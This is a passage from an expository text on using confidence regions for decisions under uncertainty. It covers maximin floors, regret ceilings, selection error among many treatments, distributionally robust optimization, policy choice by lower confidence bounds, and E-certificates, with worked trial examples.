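Suppose a planner compares ten new treatments, each with a true success rate of 50%. The estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard error. For each treatment, the analyst computes a lower limit 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. Each limit has a 95% chance of being at or below the true rate. But the planner chooses the treatment with the highest limit, and that limit is above 50% whenever any of the ten is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

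A complete model specifies all ten success rates, so a region that covers the model must cover all ten at once. The analyst therefore needs to subtract about 2.57 standard errors from each estimate instead of 1.645. The floor for the chosen treatment is then correct at least 95% of the time.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) gives a general version of this warning. Distributionally robust optimization, a common method in operations research, is maximin over a set of probability distributions. An analyst could construct a different set for each decision, so that each set contains the true distribution with the stated probability. But the set for the decision that looks best may not contain the true distribution with that probability, because the analyst used the same sample to construct the sets and to choose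 the decision.

Comparisons between actions raise the same difficulty. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) considers how to select neighborhoods that offer children good prospects. Comparing two selections requires comparing the neighborhoods that are in only one of them. Intervals that are valid for each neighborhood on its own can fail for these comparisons, so the paper develops intervals that cover all the neighborhoods simultaneously.

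Once a region covers the complete model, the planner can use it for any number of decisions. Andrews and Chen point out that readers with different aims, including aims the analyst never considered, can each compute a floor from the same region. All these floors are correct whenever the region contains the true model, which happens with probability at least 1 − α, so the readers do not have to divide α among themselves. A floor for the chosen action is also a floor for the best available action, which does at least as well. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) guarantees a floor for both the chosen policy and the best available one when a rule selects a policy by its lower confidence bound.

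### Ceilings on regret

The same proof works for regret, with the inequality reversed. Let r be the largest regret of the chosen action over the region. If the region contains the true model, the regret at that model is at most r, because the maximum was taken over a set that includes it. Point coverage therefore guarantees that the regret at the true model is at most r with probability at least 1 − α. Set coverage also guarantees this for the largest regret over the identified set.

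In the running example, the set-covering region puts the effect of switching between −0.111 and +0.148. A planner who can divide the population applies the formula for two treatments:

share = 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.111) ≈ 0.57

ceiling on regret = (0.111 × 0.148) / (0.148 + 0.111) ≈ 0.063

The planner gives the new treatment to 57% of the population, compared with 60% when it ignores sampling error. In at least 95% of samples, the success rate falls short of the best the planner could have achieved by no more than the reported ceiling, for every model in the identified set at once. Opocher suggests picturing the largest regret as the most a policymaker could owe if it had to compensate everyone to whom it assigned the wrong treatment by the size of the effect. Here that is 63 successes for every 1,000 people.

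The region with point coverage runs from −0.106 to +0.143 and also gives a share of 57%, with a slightly lower ceiling of 0.061. If the true effect is +0.12, the ceiling fails only when the upper end of the region is too low, which happens in about 5% of samples. But the largest regret over the identified set exceeds the ceiling whenever either end is wrong, which happens in about 10% of samples. Henry and Onatski's distinction therefore also applies to an ordinary trial, although here it changes the ceiling by only a quarter of a percentage point.

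Their argument does not depend on whether the planner uses maximin or minimax regret. In their example, the best action yields B/2 under each model, so offering the programme to everyone has a regret of B/2 under both. If the region omits θ₁, the planner offers the programme only to women and reports a regret ceiling of zero, but the regret of that action under θ₁ is 3B/2.

An upper bound on regret does not guarantee a minimum utility, because even the best available action may do badly. Suppose one treatment cures between 10% and 20% of patients and another cures at most 5%. Choosing the first treatment has zero regret under every model, but at least 80% of patients stay ill.

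To turn a ceiling on regret into a floor on utility, the planner needs a lower bound on the best action's utility. In the running example, the best action succeeds at least 60% of the time, because the planner could always keep the status quo. Treating 57% of the population therefore has a utility of at least about 0.537. The planner can report this floor and the regret ceiling together at the 95% level, because both hold whenever the region contains the true model.

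### When the confidence level changes the action

A planner who uses minimax regret and must treat everyone or nobody may make the same choice at any confidence level. Suppose the estimate of the effect is Y, with a normally distributed error, and the interval runs from Y − k to Y + k. If the interval contains zero, treating everyone could cause a regret of up to k − Y, and treating nobody up to k + Y. The first is smaller whenever Y is positive. Raising the confidence level increases k, which adds the same amount to both regrets and doesn't change which is smaller. If the interval excludes zero, treating everyone has no regret when Y is positive, and treating nobody has none when Y is negative, so the choice still depends only on the sign of Y.

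The as-if rule at every level α is therefore to treat everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative. Andrews and Chen give this result, as do Lim and Park. The level affects only the ceiling, which is k − |Y|, or zero if |Y| is at least k.

If the planner can divide the population, the share who get the new treatment is

1/2 + Y / (2k)

as long as the interval includes zero. This share does depend on the level, through k. For example, take a trial that followed all of its 1,000 participants and recorded 620 successes, and a status quo that succeeds 60% of the time. The estimated effect is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.0153.

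| Confidence level | Choice if all or nobody | Regret ceiling, per 1,000 people | Share treated if divisible | Regret ceiling, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Everyone | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | Everyone | 5.2 | 90% | 4.7 |
| 95% | Everyone | 10.1 | 83% | 8.4 |
| 99% | Everyone | 19.5 | 75% | 14.7 |

As the confidence level rises further, the share moves towards one half and the trial evidence influences it less. A maximin planner using the same intervals switches to the new treatment only at the 80% level, because the lower end of the interval is below zero at the other levels. So a planner who can divide the population, or who uses maximin, has to justify the choice of level.

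In the original trial, with its missing outcomes, the confidence level matters much less, because most of the region's width comes from the people lost to follow-up, and their number does not depend on the level. The two ends of the region have slightly different standard errors, so the yes-or-no rule's choice could reverse at a high enough level, but only if each end were extended by about 25 standard errors.

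### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the initial list of models is correct, the region has the stated coverage, the planner does not change the method or level after seeing the result, and the target population matches the population that was sampled.

Coverage of the listed models does not guarantee the bound if the true model is not on the initial list. In the original trial, a planner who assumes that outcomes are missing at random would report a floor of 0.617. If only 20% of the people lost to follow-up succeeded, the true success rate would be 0.56, and a floor computed this way would exceed it in more than 99.9% of samples.

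The guarantee also holds only at the region's actual coverage, which may be lower than its nominal coverage. A nominal 95% region that covers the true model 90% of the time guarantees a correct floor only 90% of the time. The planner therefore needs a uniformly valid region. Canay and Shaikh warn that a region that is only pointwise valid can have very low coverage under some distributions.

If the region is empty, the floor is infinite, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention. Andrews and Chen use the corresponding convention for losses. An infinite floor is certainly false, but it is one of the errors that the guarantee allows 5% of the time. A planner who gets an empty region should not act on the floor.

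The planner may choose the action, and even the utility function, after seeing the region, because a region that contains the true model gives correct bounds for all of them. But the guarantee can fail if the planner changes the region after seeing the bounds. Suppose a planner wants a floor above the status quo's 0.60 and has the complete trial with 620 successes. An interval with no upper limit gives a floor of 0.595 at the 95% confidence level and just over 0.600 at the 90% level. If the true rate were exactly 0.60 and the planner always lowered the confidence level until the floor rose above 0.60, every reported floor would be false.

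If each higher-level region contains the lower-level ones, the remedy is to decide in advance on the lowest acceptable level, say 90%, and claim only that level whichever region is finally used. A planner who computes two different 95% regions and reports the higher floor could be wrong in up to 10% of samples. Using 97.5% for each region lowers that limit to 5%.

A planner can choose any confidence level that suits the decision, provided that the choice does not depend on the sample. The level need not be the conventional 95%, and Manski expects that researchers who use confidence regions for decisions will do better if they stop setting it by convention.

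The last condition is that the sample comes from the population in which the policy will apply. Opocher notes that the usual minimax analysis of policy choice assumes this. Patients who volunteer for a trial may respond differently from patients the health service treats later, and a larger trial would not correct for this.

If the planner knows a limit on how much the effect in the study may differ from the effect in the target population, it can extend the region by that limit, as Lim and Park do. In the running example, suppose the two effects could differ by up to three percentage points. The set-covering region then runs from −0.141 to +0.178, and the planner treats 56% of the population with a regret ceiling of 0.079. The share treated hardly changes, but the ceiling rises by about a quarter, and its validity now also depends on the three-point limit, which the trial cannot test.

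## Which region gives the strongest bound

Any region with 95% coverage gives a valid 95% floor, but some regions give higher floors than others. In the trial, the new treatment's floor is 0.489 with set coverage and 0.494 with point coverage. A planner might also get a floor without computing a region, but Andrews and Chen prove that for every valid floor there is a region on which maximin gives a floor at least as high.

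### From a floor back to a region

Suppose an analyst recommends an action ã and reports a floor ṽ. The method can be anything, provided that the floor is correct with probability at least 1 − α whichever model is true. The proof turns this report into a region:

1. Collect every model under which the recommended action does at least as well as the analyst reported, { θ : U(ã, θ) ≥ ṽ }.
2. This region contains the true model exactly when the floor is correct, so its coverage is at least 1 − α.
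3. The lowest utility of ã on the region is at least ṽ, because the region leaves out every model under which ã does worse.
4. A maximin planner takes the action whose lowest utility on the region is highest. Since ã is one of the available actions, the planner's floor v is at least ṽ.

The new floor is valid because the region has the required coverage, and it is at least as high as the old one in every sample. If no action attains the highest possible floor, the planner can choose one whose floor is within any small margin of it, keeping ã if no other action is better.

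In the running example, suppose the analyst recommends the new treatment and reports a floor of 0.494, while the status quo succeeds 60% of the time. The region then contains every model in which the new treatment's success rate is at least 0.494. The status quo has a floor of 0.60 on that region, so the maximin planner keeps it and reports 0.60. If the status quo succeeded 45% of the time, the planner would follow the recommendation and the floor would stay at 0.494.

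Kiyani, Pappas, Roth and Hassani had already proved a similar result for machine-learning predictions, where the unknown is a new case's outcome rather than a fixed model. Andrews and Chen reached theirs independently.

### What the converse leaves open

The theorem applies only to floors, and a decision with a higher floor can have a worse actual result. If the new treatment's true success rate were 0.70, keeping the status quo would raise the floor from 0.494 to 0.60 but lower the actual success rate by ten percentage points. A planner who cares about the floor only as a safeguard may reasonably prefer the analyst's recommendation.

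The theorem also does not rank regions. Andrews and Chen count one floor as at least as good as another if, for every model and every threshold, it is at least as likely to exceed the threshold. Many pairs of floors cannot be ranked this way, because each is higher in some samples. The ordering is too weak to rule out even absurd regions. Suppose a planner ignores the data and reports, at random, an empty region 5% of the time and the complete list of models otherwise. This region has 95% coverage. Its floor is worthless in 95% of samples and infinite in the rest, yet no sensible floor is better by this standard, because none is infinite as often.

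The inverted region is also of little use for other decisions. It restricts only how well ã performs, so someone with a different utility function may learn almost nothing from it. A planner still has to decide which region to compute, and with several uncertain actions, the main difficulty is selection error.

### Selection error

In the earlier example of ten equally good treatments, the highest of the ten separate lower limits was too high in about 40% of samples. This happens because the highest estimate is usually too high by chance. It exceeds the true success rate by 1.54 standard errors on average, even though the estimate for any single treatment is right on average.

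The joint multiple of 2.57 that corrects this solves Φ(c)¹⁰ = 0.95. It grows slowly with the number of treatments, to 3.28 for a hundred and 3.88 for a thousand. A smaller multiple is enough if the errors are positively correlated, for instance because all the treatments share a control group, since the estimates tend to be too high or too low together. For ten treatments, the union bound gives a multiple of 2.58, which works for any correlation.

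The 40% failure rate is specific to a tie. If one treatment were truly five standard errors better than the other nine, it would almost always have the highest estimate, and a deduction of 1.645 standard errors would fail only about 5% of the time. But the planner does not know whether the treatments are tied, so a guarantee for every possible model has to cover a tie.

A known status quo has no estimation error, so its floor is its known success rate. Adding it to a list of ten new treatments therefore leaves the multiple at 2.57. With one new treatment and a known status quo, the planner can use 1.645, because only one estimate can be wrong.

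### Fixed-width and standardised regions

When some estimates are more precise than others, a planner can allow for errors in all of them in at least two ways. A *fixed-width* region subtracts the same amount from every estimate, which is the 95th percentile of the largest error in units of utility, such as percentage points. A *standardised* region subtracts the same number of standard errors from every estimate, and therefore less from the more precise ones.

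On a fixed-width region, the treatment with the highest estimate also has the highest lower limit. The common practice of choosing that treatment is therefore a maximin rule, provided the planner also reports its fixed-width lower limit. On a standardised region, the treatment with the highest estimate may not have the highest lower limit.

Suppose nine treatments have a standard error of 0.01 and the tenth has one of 0.05. Nearly all the large errors come from the tenth, so the fixed-width deduction is about 1.645 × 0.05, or 0.082, for every treatment. The standardised deduction is 0.026 for each of the nine and 0.128 for the tenth. If the best estimate among the nine is 0.66, the floors depend on the tenth treatment's estimate as follows.

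| Estimate for the tenth treatment | Fixed width | Standardised, choosing the highest estimate | Standardised, choosing the highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.578 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| 0.70 | 0.618 | 0.572 | 0.634 |
| 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

The last column is never lower than the one before it, because it gives the largest of the same ten lower limits from which the earlier column takes the one for the highest estimate. A planner who has computed a standardised region and wants a high floor therefore has no reason to report the limit for the highest estimate rather than the largest limit.

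Neither the standardised region nor the fixed-width region always gives the higher floor. A single imprecise treatment increases the fixed-width deduction for all the others, which lowers the floor when one of the precise treatments wins. But the fixed-width deduction for the imprecise treatment is smaller than the standardised one, so the fixed-width floor is higher when that treatment is far ahead. The planner has to choose a region before seeing the estimates, and the standardised region seems better if a few treatments are very imprecise and unlikely to win.

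The middle row also shows why the planner's starting region matters. Suppose an analyst certifies the tenth treatment at 0.572, and the planner inverts this report as in the proof. The resulting region requires the tenth treatment's success rate to be at least 0.572 but doesn't restrict the other nine rates, which could be as low as zero, so the planner ends up with 0.572 again. The original standardised region gives 0.634 because it also limits the other treatments' success rates.

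### Choosing the policy with the highest lower limit

*Policy Learning with Confidence*, by Chernozhukov, Lee, Rosen and Sun, develops the standardised approach into a general rule for choosing among policies. The planner gives each policy the score

estimated utility − k × standard error

and selects the policy with the highest score. With k = 0 this is the policy with the highest estimate, a rule that economists call *empirical welfare maximization*. The proposed rule sets *k* at the 95th percentile of the largest standardised error over all the policies on the list. Analysts find this percentile by simulation, drawing many sets of errors with the estimated correlations and recording the largest each time.

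All the scores are then correct lower limits at once with probability 95%, so

utility of the best policy ≥ utility of the chosen policy ≥ highest score

holds with at least that probability. If the errors are only approximately normal, the probability may be slightly lower, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

The rule also limits regret when the best policy happens to have a precise estimate. Take the ten treatments again, and suppose that one of the nine precise ones is the best. With probability at least 90%, the regret of the rule is at most

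0.01 × (2.57 + 1.645) ≈ 0.042

where 0.01 is the best treatment's standard error. The corresponding limit for choosing the highest estimate is 0.01 × 1.645 + 0.05 × 2.57, or about 0.145, because the imprecise treatment might win by luck. If the imprecise treatment is the best one, both limits are about 0.21 and the rule has no advantage. The planner cannot report these limits as ceilings, since they depend on which treatment is best.

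The paper applies the rule to public spending. It measures utility by the *marginal value of public funds*, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. The data are estimates for 14 American programmes that researchers evaluated in randomized trials. The planner may divide a budget among the programmes in any proportions.

| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimated value per dollar | Floor |
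|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | All to wrap-around employment services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | Highest lower limit | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, most of the rest to job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | All to Head Start | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower limit | 51% to Head Start, 49% to college grants in Wisconsin | 1.64 | 0.76 |

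For adults, following the rule lowers the estimated value by 0.22 and raises the floor by more than 3. The estimate for wrap-around services has a standard error of 1.11, against 0.04 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Selection error explains only part of the difference in floors, because even if a planner had chosen wrap-around services before seeing the estimates, deducting 1.645 standard errors would have left a floor of −0.44.

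Job training receives a small share because of diversification. Its estimate is higher than Medicaid's, and because the estimates come from separate trials, moving the first 1% of the budget into it slightly reduces the standard error of the whole allocation. The reduction is larger for young people, where the standard error is 0.47 for Head Start (a preschool programme) and 0.38 for the Wisconsin grants, but about 0.30 when the budget is divided between them.

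These floors account only for sampling error. The paper uses each original study's method of valuing benefits, although other methods would raise some of the estimates for early childhood programmes. It also infers the standard errors from published intervals, some of which are asymmetric or include more than sampling error.

The trade-off is less one-sided for young people than for adults, since the planner gives up 0.20 of estimated value to raise the floor by 0.28. A government that makes many such decisions and cares about their total value might prefer the programmes with higher estimates. The rule also disadvantages little-studied programmes, because a small trial produces a large standard error however good the programme is.

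Since *k* depends on the whole list of policies, the rule has a form of menu dependence that maximin lacks when the planner knows the set of models. Suppose policy A has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, and policy B an estimate of 0.61 with a standard error of 0.01. With only these two policies and independent errors, *k* is 1.95, the lower limits are 0.602 and 0.590, and the planner chooses A. Adding eight clearly inferior policies raises *k* to 2.57, which lowers the limits to 0.572 and 0.584, and the planner chooses B. The paper's appendix develops a version that first removes clearly inferior policies. The planner can also avoid the problem by computing one region for a fixed set of unknowns, regardless of the menu.

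### When one side of the region is enough

A region can also be larger than necessary because it guards against errors in a harmless direction. If no action's utility falls as the success rate rises, the worst case is always at the lower end of the region. The upper limit then doesn't affect the floor, so the planner can drop it and allow the whole 5% of errors at the lower end.

In the running example with a known status quo of 0.45, the set-covering region has a lower end of 0.489, so the planner switches and certifies a gain of 0.039. That region allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided region subtracts 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the lower end to 0.494 and the certified gain to 0.044. The planner loses only the upper end, which a maximin rule doesn't use, and the lower bound still holds simultaneously for every model in the identified set.

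Using a one-sided region instead of a two-sided one can also change which action the planner chooses. Suppose the status quo succeeds 60% of the time, and a trial of a new treatment with complete records found 628 successes among 1,000 people. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the new treatment's success rate starts at 0.598, so a maximin planner keeps the status quo, but the one-sided 95% region starts at 0.603, so the planner switches.

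Under minimax regret, the upper end of the region determines how much the planner could lose by not switching. A one-sided region for the original trial would allow any success rate from 0.494 to 1. With a status quo of 0.60, the planner would then give the new treatment to 79% of people instead of 57%, and the upper bound on regret would rise from about 0.06 to 0.084.

For one class of problems, Andrews and Chen can say which region is best. Suppose that the model is a single number θ and that no action's utility falls as θ rises. A lower confidence limit L is *uniformly most accurate* if no other valid limit L′ at the same level is less likely to fall short of the truth by any given amount:

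P(L ≤ θ − t) ≤ P(L′ ≤ θ − t) for every t > 0 and every θ

By the theorem, maximin on the region above such a limit gives the best floor, provided the limit exists and mild technical conditions hold. This means that for every threshold below the best utility achievable under the true model, the resulting floor *v* is no more likely than any other valid floor to be at or below that threshold. The restriction to these thresholds keeps infinite floors from counting in favor of the absurd region that is empty 5% of the time.

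The proof again turns a rival floor into a region, whose lower end is the smallest θ at which the rival action's utility reaches that floor. Whenever the floor is correct, this θ is at or below the true one, so it is a valid lower confidence limit. It therefore falls below the true θ by any given amount at least as often as the uniformly most accurate limit does. The same comparison holds for the floors because the best achievable utility never falls as θ rises.

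When the data are a single normal estimate of a treatment's effect, with a known standard error, the best rule in this sense is to treat everyone if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero and nobody otherwise. This is the one-sided test at the 5% level. A planner who wants the strongest possible floor therefore has a reason to use the test, but a minimax-regret planner does not. The theorem does not cover the ten-treatment case, where the model consists of ten numbers and a uniformly most accurate limit does not generally exist. It also does not cover regret, which can rise or fall as the effect increases.

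### Sets that miss the true distribution

Operations researchers used as-if rules for years before econometricians studied their guarantees. In *robust optimization*, the planner picks the action that does best in the worst case over a set of possible values for an uncertain quantity, such as the returns on investments. In an early example from 2003, Goldfarb and Iyengar chose a portfolio this way, using regression and a standard statistical test to decide how large the set of means and covariances should be. Later work produced valid bounds from sets that often or always exclude the truth, which seems to contradict the converse theorem.

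Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, consider a planner who wants a requirement to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner can guarantee this by meeting the requirement for every outcome in a suitable set, and the probability of that set can often be much smaller than 1 − ε. For example, suppose ten investments have independent returns, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Take the set of all combinations of returns within a distance of 1.645 from the origin. For any portfolio fixed in advance, the worst return in this set is 1.645 of the portfolio's standard deviations below zero, and the actual return is better than that 95% of the time. The set itself contains the actual combination of returns only about 1.2% of the time, but most combinations outside it still give the portfolio a return above the bound. A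 set that contained the actual combination 95% of the time would need a radius of 4.28, which would make the bound much more pessimistic than a 95% guarantee for the portfolio requires.

The general condition is that, for each direction, the outcome must lie no farther out than the set extends, with probability at least 1 − ε. The set's support function gives how far it extends in each direction. This condition is enough for any requirement that is linear in the outcome, and for many others.

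This set contains outcomes, whereas a model here is a probability distribution over outcomes. When the distribution is unknown, Bertsimas and colleagues first compute a region of distributions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, and then make the set of outcomes large enough for every distribution in the region. The region of distributions has ordinary coverage, so their method does not conflict with the converse. They also warn that when there are several requirements, looking at the data before dividing the allowed failure probability among them can make the guarantee fail much more often than stated, unless the region of distributions does not depend on the division.

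A harder case to reconcile appears in the work of Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where the set does consist of distributions. It contains every way of giving weights w₁, …, w_n to the *n* observations such that the weights add up to 1 and

−2 Σ log(n w_i) ≤ q

Equal weights make the left side zero, and a larger *q* allows more uneven weights. If the outcome can take only *k* values, the planner can set *q* to the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, so that the set covers the true distribution 95% of the time. In large samples, the worst case for any action is then about √*q* standard errors from its estimate, which is 3.08 standard errors for five possible values and 5.49 for twenty.

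This is excessive for one action chosen in advance, because the planner needs to bound only one average. Lam takes *q* from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so √q is 1.96 for any *k*. The smaller set covers the true distribution less than 95% of the time, and never when the outcome is continuous, because every distribution in the set puts all its probability on the values already observed. Its bounds on the average are still valid. In simulations of a seller who orders stock before knowing the demand, with 30 observations, the interval from the larger set contained the true expected loss in more than 99% of samples, and the interval from the smaller set did so in 94% to 95%.

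Selection error returns when the seller uses the data to choose how much to order. With twenty possible order quantities and five possible values of demand, the smaller set gave intervals that were all correct in only 86% to 87% of samples. Lam instead takes *q* from the largest squared standardised error over all the actions, which raised the figure to between 94% and 95%. The worst case for each action is then approximately its estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, with the same multiple for every action. This is nearly the same as the lower limit in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, except that Lam controls errors in both directions. Working with weights can keep the search for the best action a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably, when subtracting standard errors directly would not.

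The converse theorem also applies to these bounds, but with a region different from Lam's set. If v(a) is the lowest expected utility of action *a* over Lam's set, the region consists of all distributions, including continuous ones, under which every action *a* has an expected utility of at least v(a). It contains all of Lam's set and many other distributions. It contains the true distribution exactly when every v(a) is a correct lower bound, so it has the required coverage. The lowest expected utility of each action over this region is again v(a), because the region excludes anything lower and Lam's set already attains v(a). Taking the worst case over Lam's set therefore gives the same answer as taking it over a larger region that, unlike Lam's set, has the required coverage.

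*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) proves a related result without the correction for many actions. It uses sets based on a wider family of distance measures and bounds the expected loss of the best available action. If exactly one action is best, one degree of freedom gives the right coverage in large samples. For a one-sided bound, the planner can reduce √q from 1.96 to 1.645. In general, the action taken may have a higher expected loss than the best available action, so a bound on the best action's loss does not limit the loss of the action taken. This difference matters little when one action is clearly best and the sample is large, because the planner then almost always chooses that action or one very close to it.

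The reduced deduction fails when several actions are equally good. Duchi and colleagues give a formula for the coverage in this case, and for ten such actions with independent errors it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This is the selection error described earlier. Their simpler rule suits a planner who has good reason to expect one action to be clearly best, but a planner who needs a guarantee for every model has to use the joint multiple.

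Small regions of this kind give higher floors because their guarantees are narrower. Subtracting 5.49 standard errors from each estimate gives a floor that holds for every possible utility function at once, while subtracting 1.96 gives one that holds for a single average. An analyst who knows the decision should build the region around the actions under consideration, and one who is publishing data for unknown readers may have to accept the lower floors.

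All of these rules assume that the data include the outcome of every person sampled. If some outcomes are missing, the planner can apply the same deduction to the estimated lower bound of each success rate. For instance, if the trial of 1,000 people were one of ten independent trials of different treatments, each losing some participants, the new treatment's floor would be 0.52 − 2.57 × 0.0158, or about 0.479. The missing outcomes would lower the floor far more than the allowance for selection does. If the 200 lost people had succeeded as often as the others, the estimate before any deduction would have been 0.65 rather than 0.52.

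## What can happen when the bound fails

A 95% floor may be too high in 5% of samples, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. In the trial the excess would usually be small. If everyone lost to follow-up failed, the new treatment's success rate is 0.52, and when the one-sided floor is above that rate, it is above it by less than one percentage point on average. But this is because the sampling errors are roughly normal. A floor that was 50 points too high in 5% of samples would also be a valid 95% floor.

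The 5% is also a share of all samples, and the bound can fail more often among the samples that lead the planner to act. Suppose a health service tests 1,000 treatments, each in a trial with complete records for 1,000 people, and adopts a treatment if its one-sided 95% floor is above the status quo's success rate of 0.60. If 900 of the treatments succeed 60% of the time and the other 100 succeed 65% of the time, the service will adopt about 140 treatments, 45 of which are no better than the status quo. The floor is too high for about 50 of the 140, or 36%, although it is too high in only 5% of all the trials. A planner with one favorable floor therefore can't conclude that it has a 95% chance of being correct. That chance depends on how common good treatments are, which the calculation of the region doesn't take into account.

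These errors do no harm, because every adopted treatment is at least as good as the status quo. To judge the damage from false bounds, the planner has to consider how far off they are as well as how often they occur.

### Adopting a recommendation or keeping a safe option

Andrews and Chen do this for a decision maker who relies on an analyst. The analyst recommends an action and reports a ceiling R on its loss, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The decision maker can adopt the recommendation or choose a safe option whose loss, C, is known. All losses lie between 0 and 1. The simplest policy is to adopt only when R is at most C, and its expected loss has a limit:

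1. If the decision maker keeps the safe option, the loss is C.
2. If the decision maker adopts and the ceiling is correct, the loss is at most R, and therefore at most C.
3. If the decision maker adopts and the ceiling is wrong, the loss could be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the safe option.
4. The ceiling is wrong with probability at most α, so

expected loss ≤ C + α(1 − C)

With C = 0.30 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.335. In the running example, the loss is the share of patients for whom treatment fails, and the status quo has C = 0.40. A planner who switches only when the new treatment's floor is at least 0.60 has a failure rate of at most 0.43, averaged over possible samples.

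No smaller limit holds for every valid certificate. The expected loss reaches the limit if the recommended action loses exactly C whenever the ceiling is correct and loses 1 in the 5% of samples where the ceiling is wrong. In an ordinary trial with complete records for 1,000 people and a one-sided 95% floor, switching by this policy raises the expected failure rate by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point, whatever the new treatment's true success rate. This is far below the limit of three points, which assumes only that the certificate is valid.

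Such a person can lower the limit by asking for more confidence. At the 99% level it falls from 0.335 to 0.307. The decision maker could also toss a coin before adopting, which halves the possible excess, for a limit of 0.3175. Andrews and Chen give another limit that takes account of how low the ceilings tend to be:

expected loss ≤ α + the average of min(R, C)

If the analyst reports a ceiling of 0.10 in half of all samples and a ceiling above 0.30 in the other half, the expected loss is at most 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which is less than the loss from the safe option. But the decision maker usually doesn't know in advance how often the analyst will report a low ceiling.

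The decision maker also has to trust that the certificate is valid. If losses are in money, the analyst could back the certificate by selling insurance before anyone sees the data. Each policy would cost five cents and pay a dollar if the loss exceeded the ceiling. If the certificates are valid at the 95% level, the analyst would not lose money on average.

### Weighing a prior against the worst case

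A decision maker who cared only about the worst case would ignore the analyst, since the safe option is certain to lose no more than C. Andrews and Chen therefore consider someone who also has a prior, and who minimizes

(1 − ω) × (expected loss under the prior) + ω × (largest expected loss that a valid certificate allows)

where ω is the weight on the worst case.

Suppose the decision maker believes that the actual loss averages half the certified loss. With C = 0.30, a pure Bayesian would adopt the recommended action whenever its certified loss was below 0.60. If the certified loss is between 0.30 and 0.60, the decision maker expects the recommended action to beat the safe option, but it could do worse even if the actual loss does not exceed the certified loss.

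Andrews and Chen look for the best rule that depends only on the certified loss. They assume that the decision maker expects higher actual losses when the certified loss is higher, and expects the recommended action to beat the safe option when the certified loss equals C. The best rule is then either never to adopt or to proceed as follows:

- If R is at most C, adopt.
- If R is between C and the Bayesian's break-even point, adopt with probability k / (R − C), or with certainty if this is more than 1.
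- If R is at or above the break-even point, keep the safe option.

The probability of adoption falls as R rises because the action could lose R − C more than the safe option even if the ceiling is correct. The rule keeps the product of this extra loss and the probability of adoption at or below k. A decision maker who puts more weight on the worst case uses a smaller k.

Suppose α = 0.05 and the decision maker considers every certified loss from 0 to 1 equally likely. This gives the following probabilities of adoption.

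| Weight on the worst case | R = 0.25 | R = 0.40 | R = 0.50 | R = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 69% | 34% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a weight of 0.3, the best rule is already close to adopting only when R is at most C. When the weight is above about 0.66, the decision maker never adopts, because even a low ceiling might be wrong.

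### When losses have no upper limit

If the largest possible loss is M instead of 1, the limit for the simple policy becomes C + α(M − C). A 95% certificate (α = 0.05) then doesn't protect against a rare disaster, because the limit is about 50 when C = 0.30 and M = 1,000, and there is no limit if losses can be arbitrarily large.

Andrews and Chen propose a different guarantee for this case. They call R an *E-certificate* if losses cannot be negative and

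the expected value of (loss / R) is at most 1, whichever model is true

The average ratio of loss to R must now be at most 1, and a large overshoot raises that average more than a small one. The loss can therefore exceed 20 times R in at most 5% of samples, and 1,000 times R in at most 0.1%.

To construct such a certificate, the analyst needs an *e-variable* for each model θ. This is a nonnegative function E(Y, θ) of the data Y whose expected value is at most 1 if θ is true. Its value in a particular sample is an *e-value*. It is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against θ. If θ is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payoff is evidence against θ. For example, if a normal estimate lies z standard errors above the value that θ predicts, exp(2z − 2) is an e-variable. It equals 0.14 when the estimate matches the prediction and 55 when the estimate is three standard errors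 too high.

The statistician Peter Grünwald proposed in 2023 that the planner choose the action *a* that minimizes the largest value, over all models, of

L(a, θ) / E(Y, θ)

where L is the loss. He calls 1/E(Y, θ) the *E-posterior*. The planner never removes a model from the list but gives less weight to its losses as the evidence against it grows. The minimized value is an E-certificate. Because R is the largest of these ratios, it is at least L(a, θ₀) / E(Y, θ₀) for the true model θ₀. The loss divided by R is therefore at most E(Y, θ₀), which has an expected value of at most 1. Andrews and Chen also prove the counterpart of their converse theorem: for any valid E-certificate, some choice of e-variables gives one at least as low, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

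Suppose two models are possible and the data give an e-value of 0.5 for model 1 and 20 for model 2. Action B loses 5 under either model. Action A loses 1 under model 1 but much more under model 2.

| Action | Loss under model 1 | Loss under model 2 | Largest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if model 2 is bad | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| A, if model 2 is a disaster | 1 | 4,000 | 200 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

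Under Grünwald's rule, the planner chooses A if A could lose 40, and B if A could lose 4,000. The true model has an e-value of 20 or more in at most 5% of samples, so dropping every model with an e-value that high gives a 95% confidence region. A planner who minimized the worst loss over that region would choose A in both cases and report that the loss is at most 1, because the region excludes model 2.

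An E-certificate also limits the expected loss from adopting a recommendation. Suppose again that the decision maker adopts only when R is at most C. On adopting, the loss equals (loss / R) × R, which is at most (loss / R) × C. Otherwise the loss is C. In both cases it is at most

C × (1 + loss / R)

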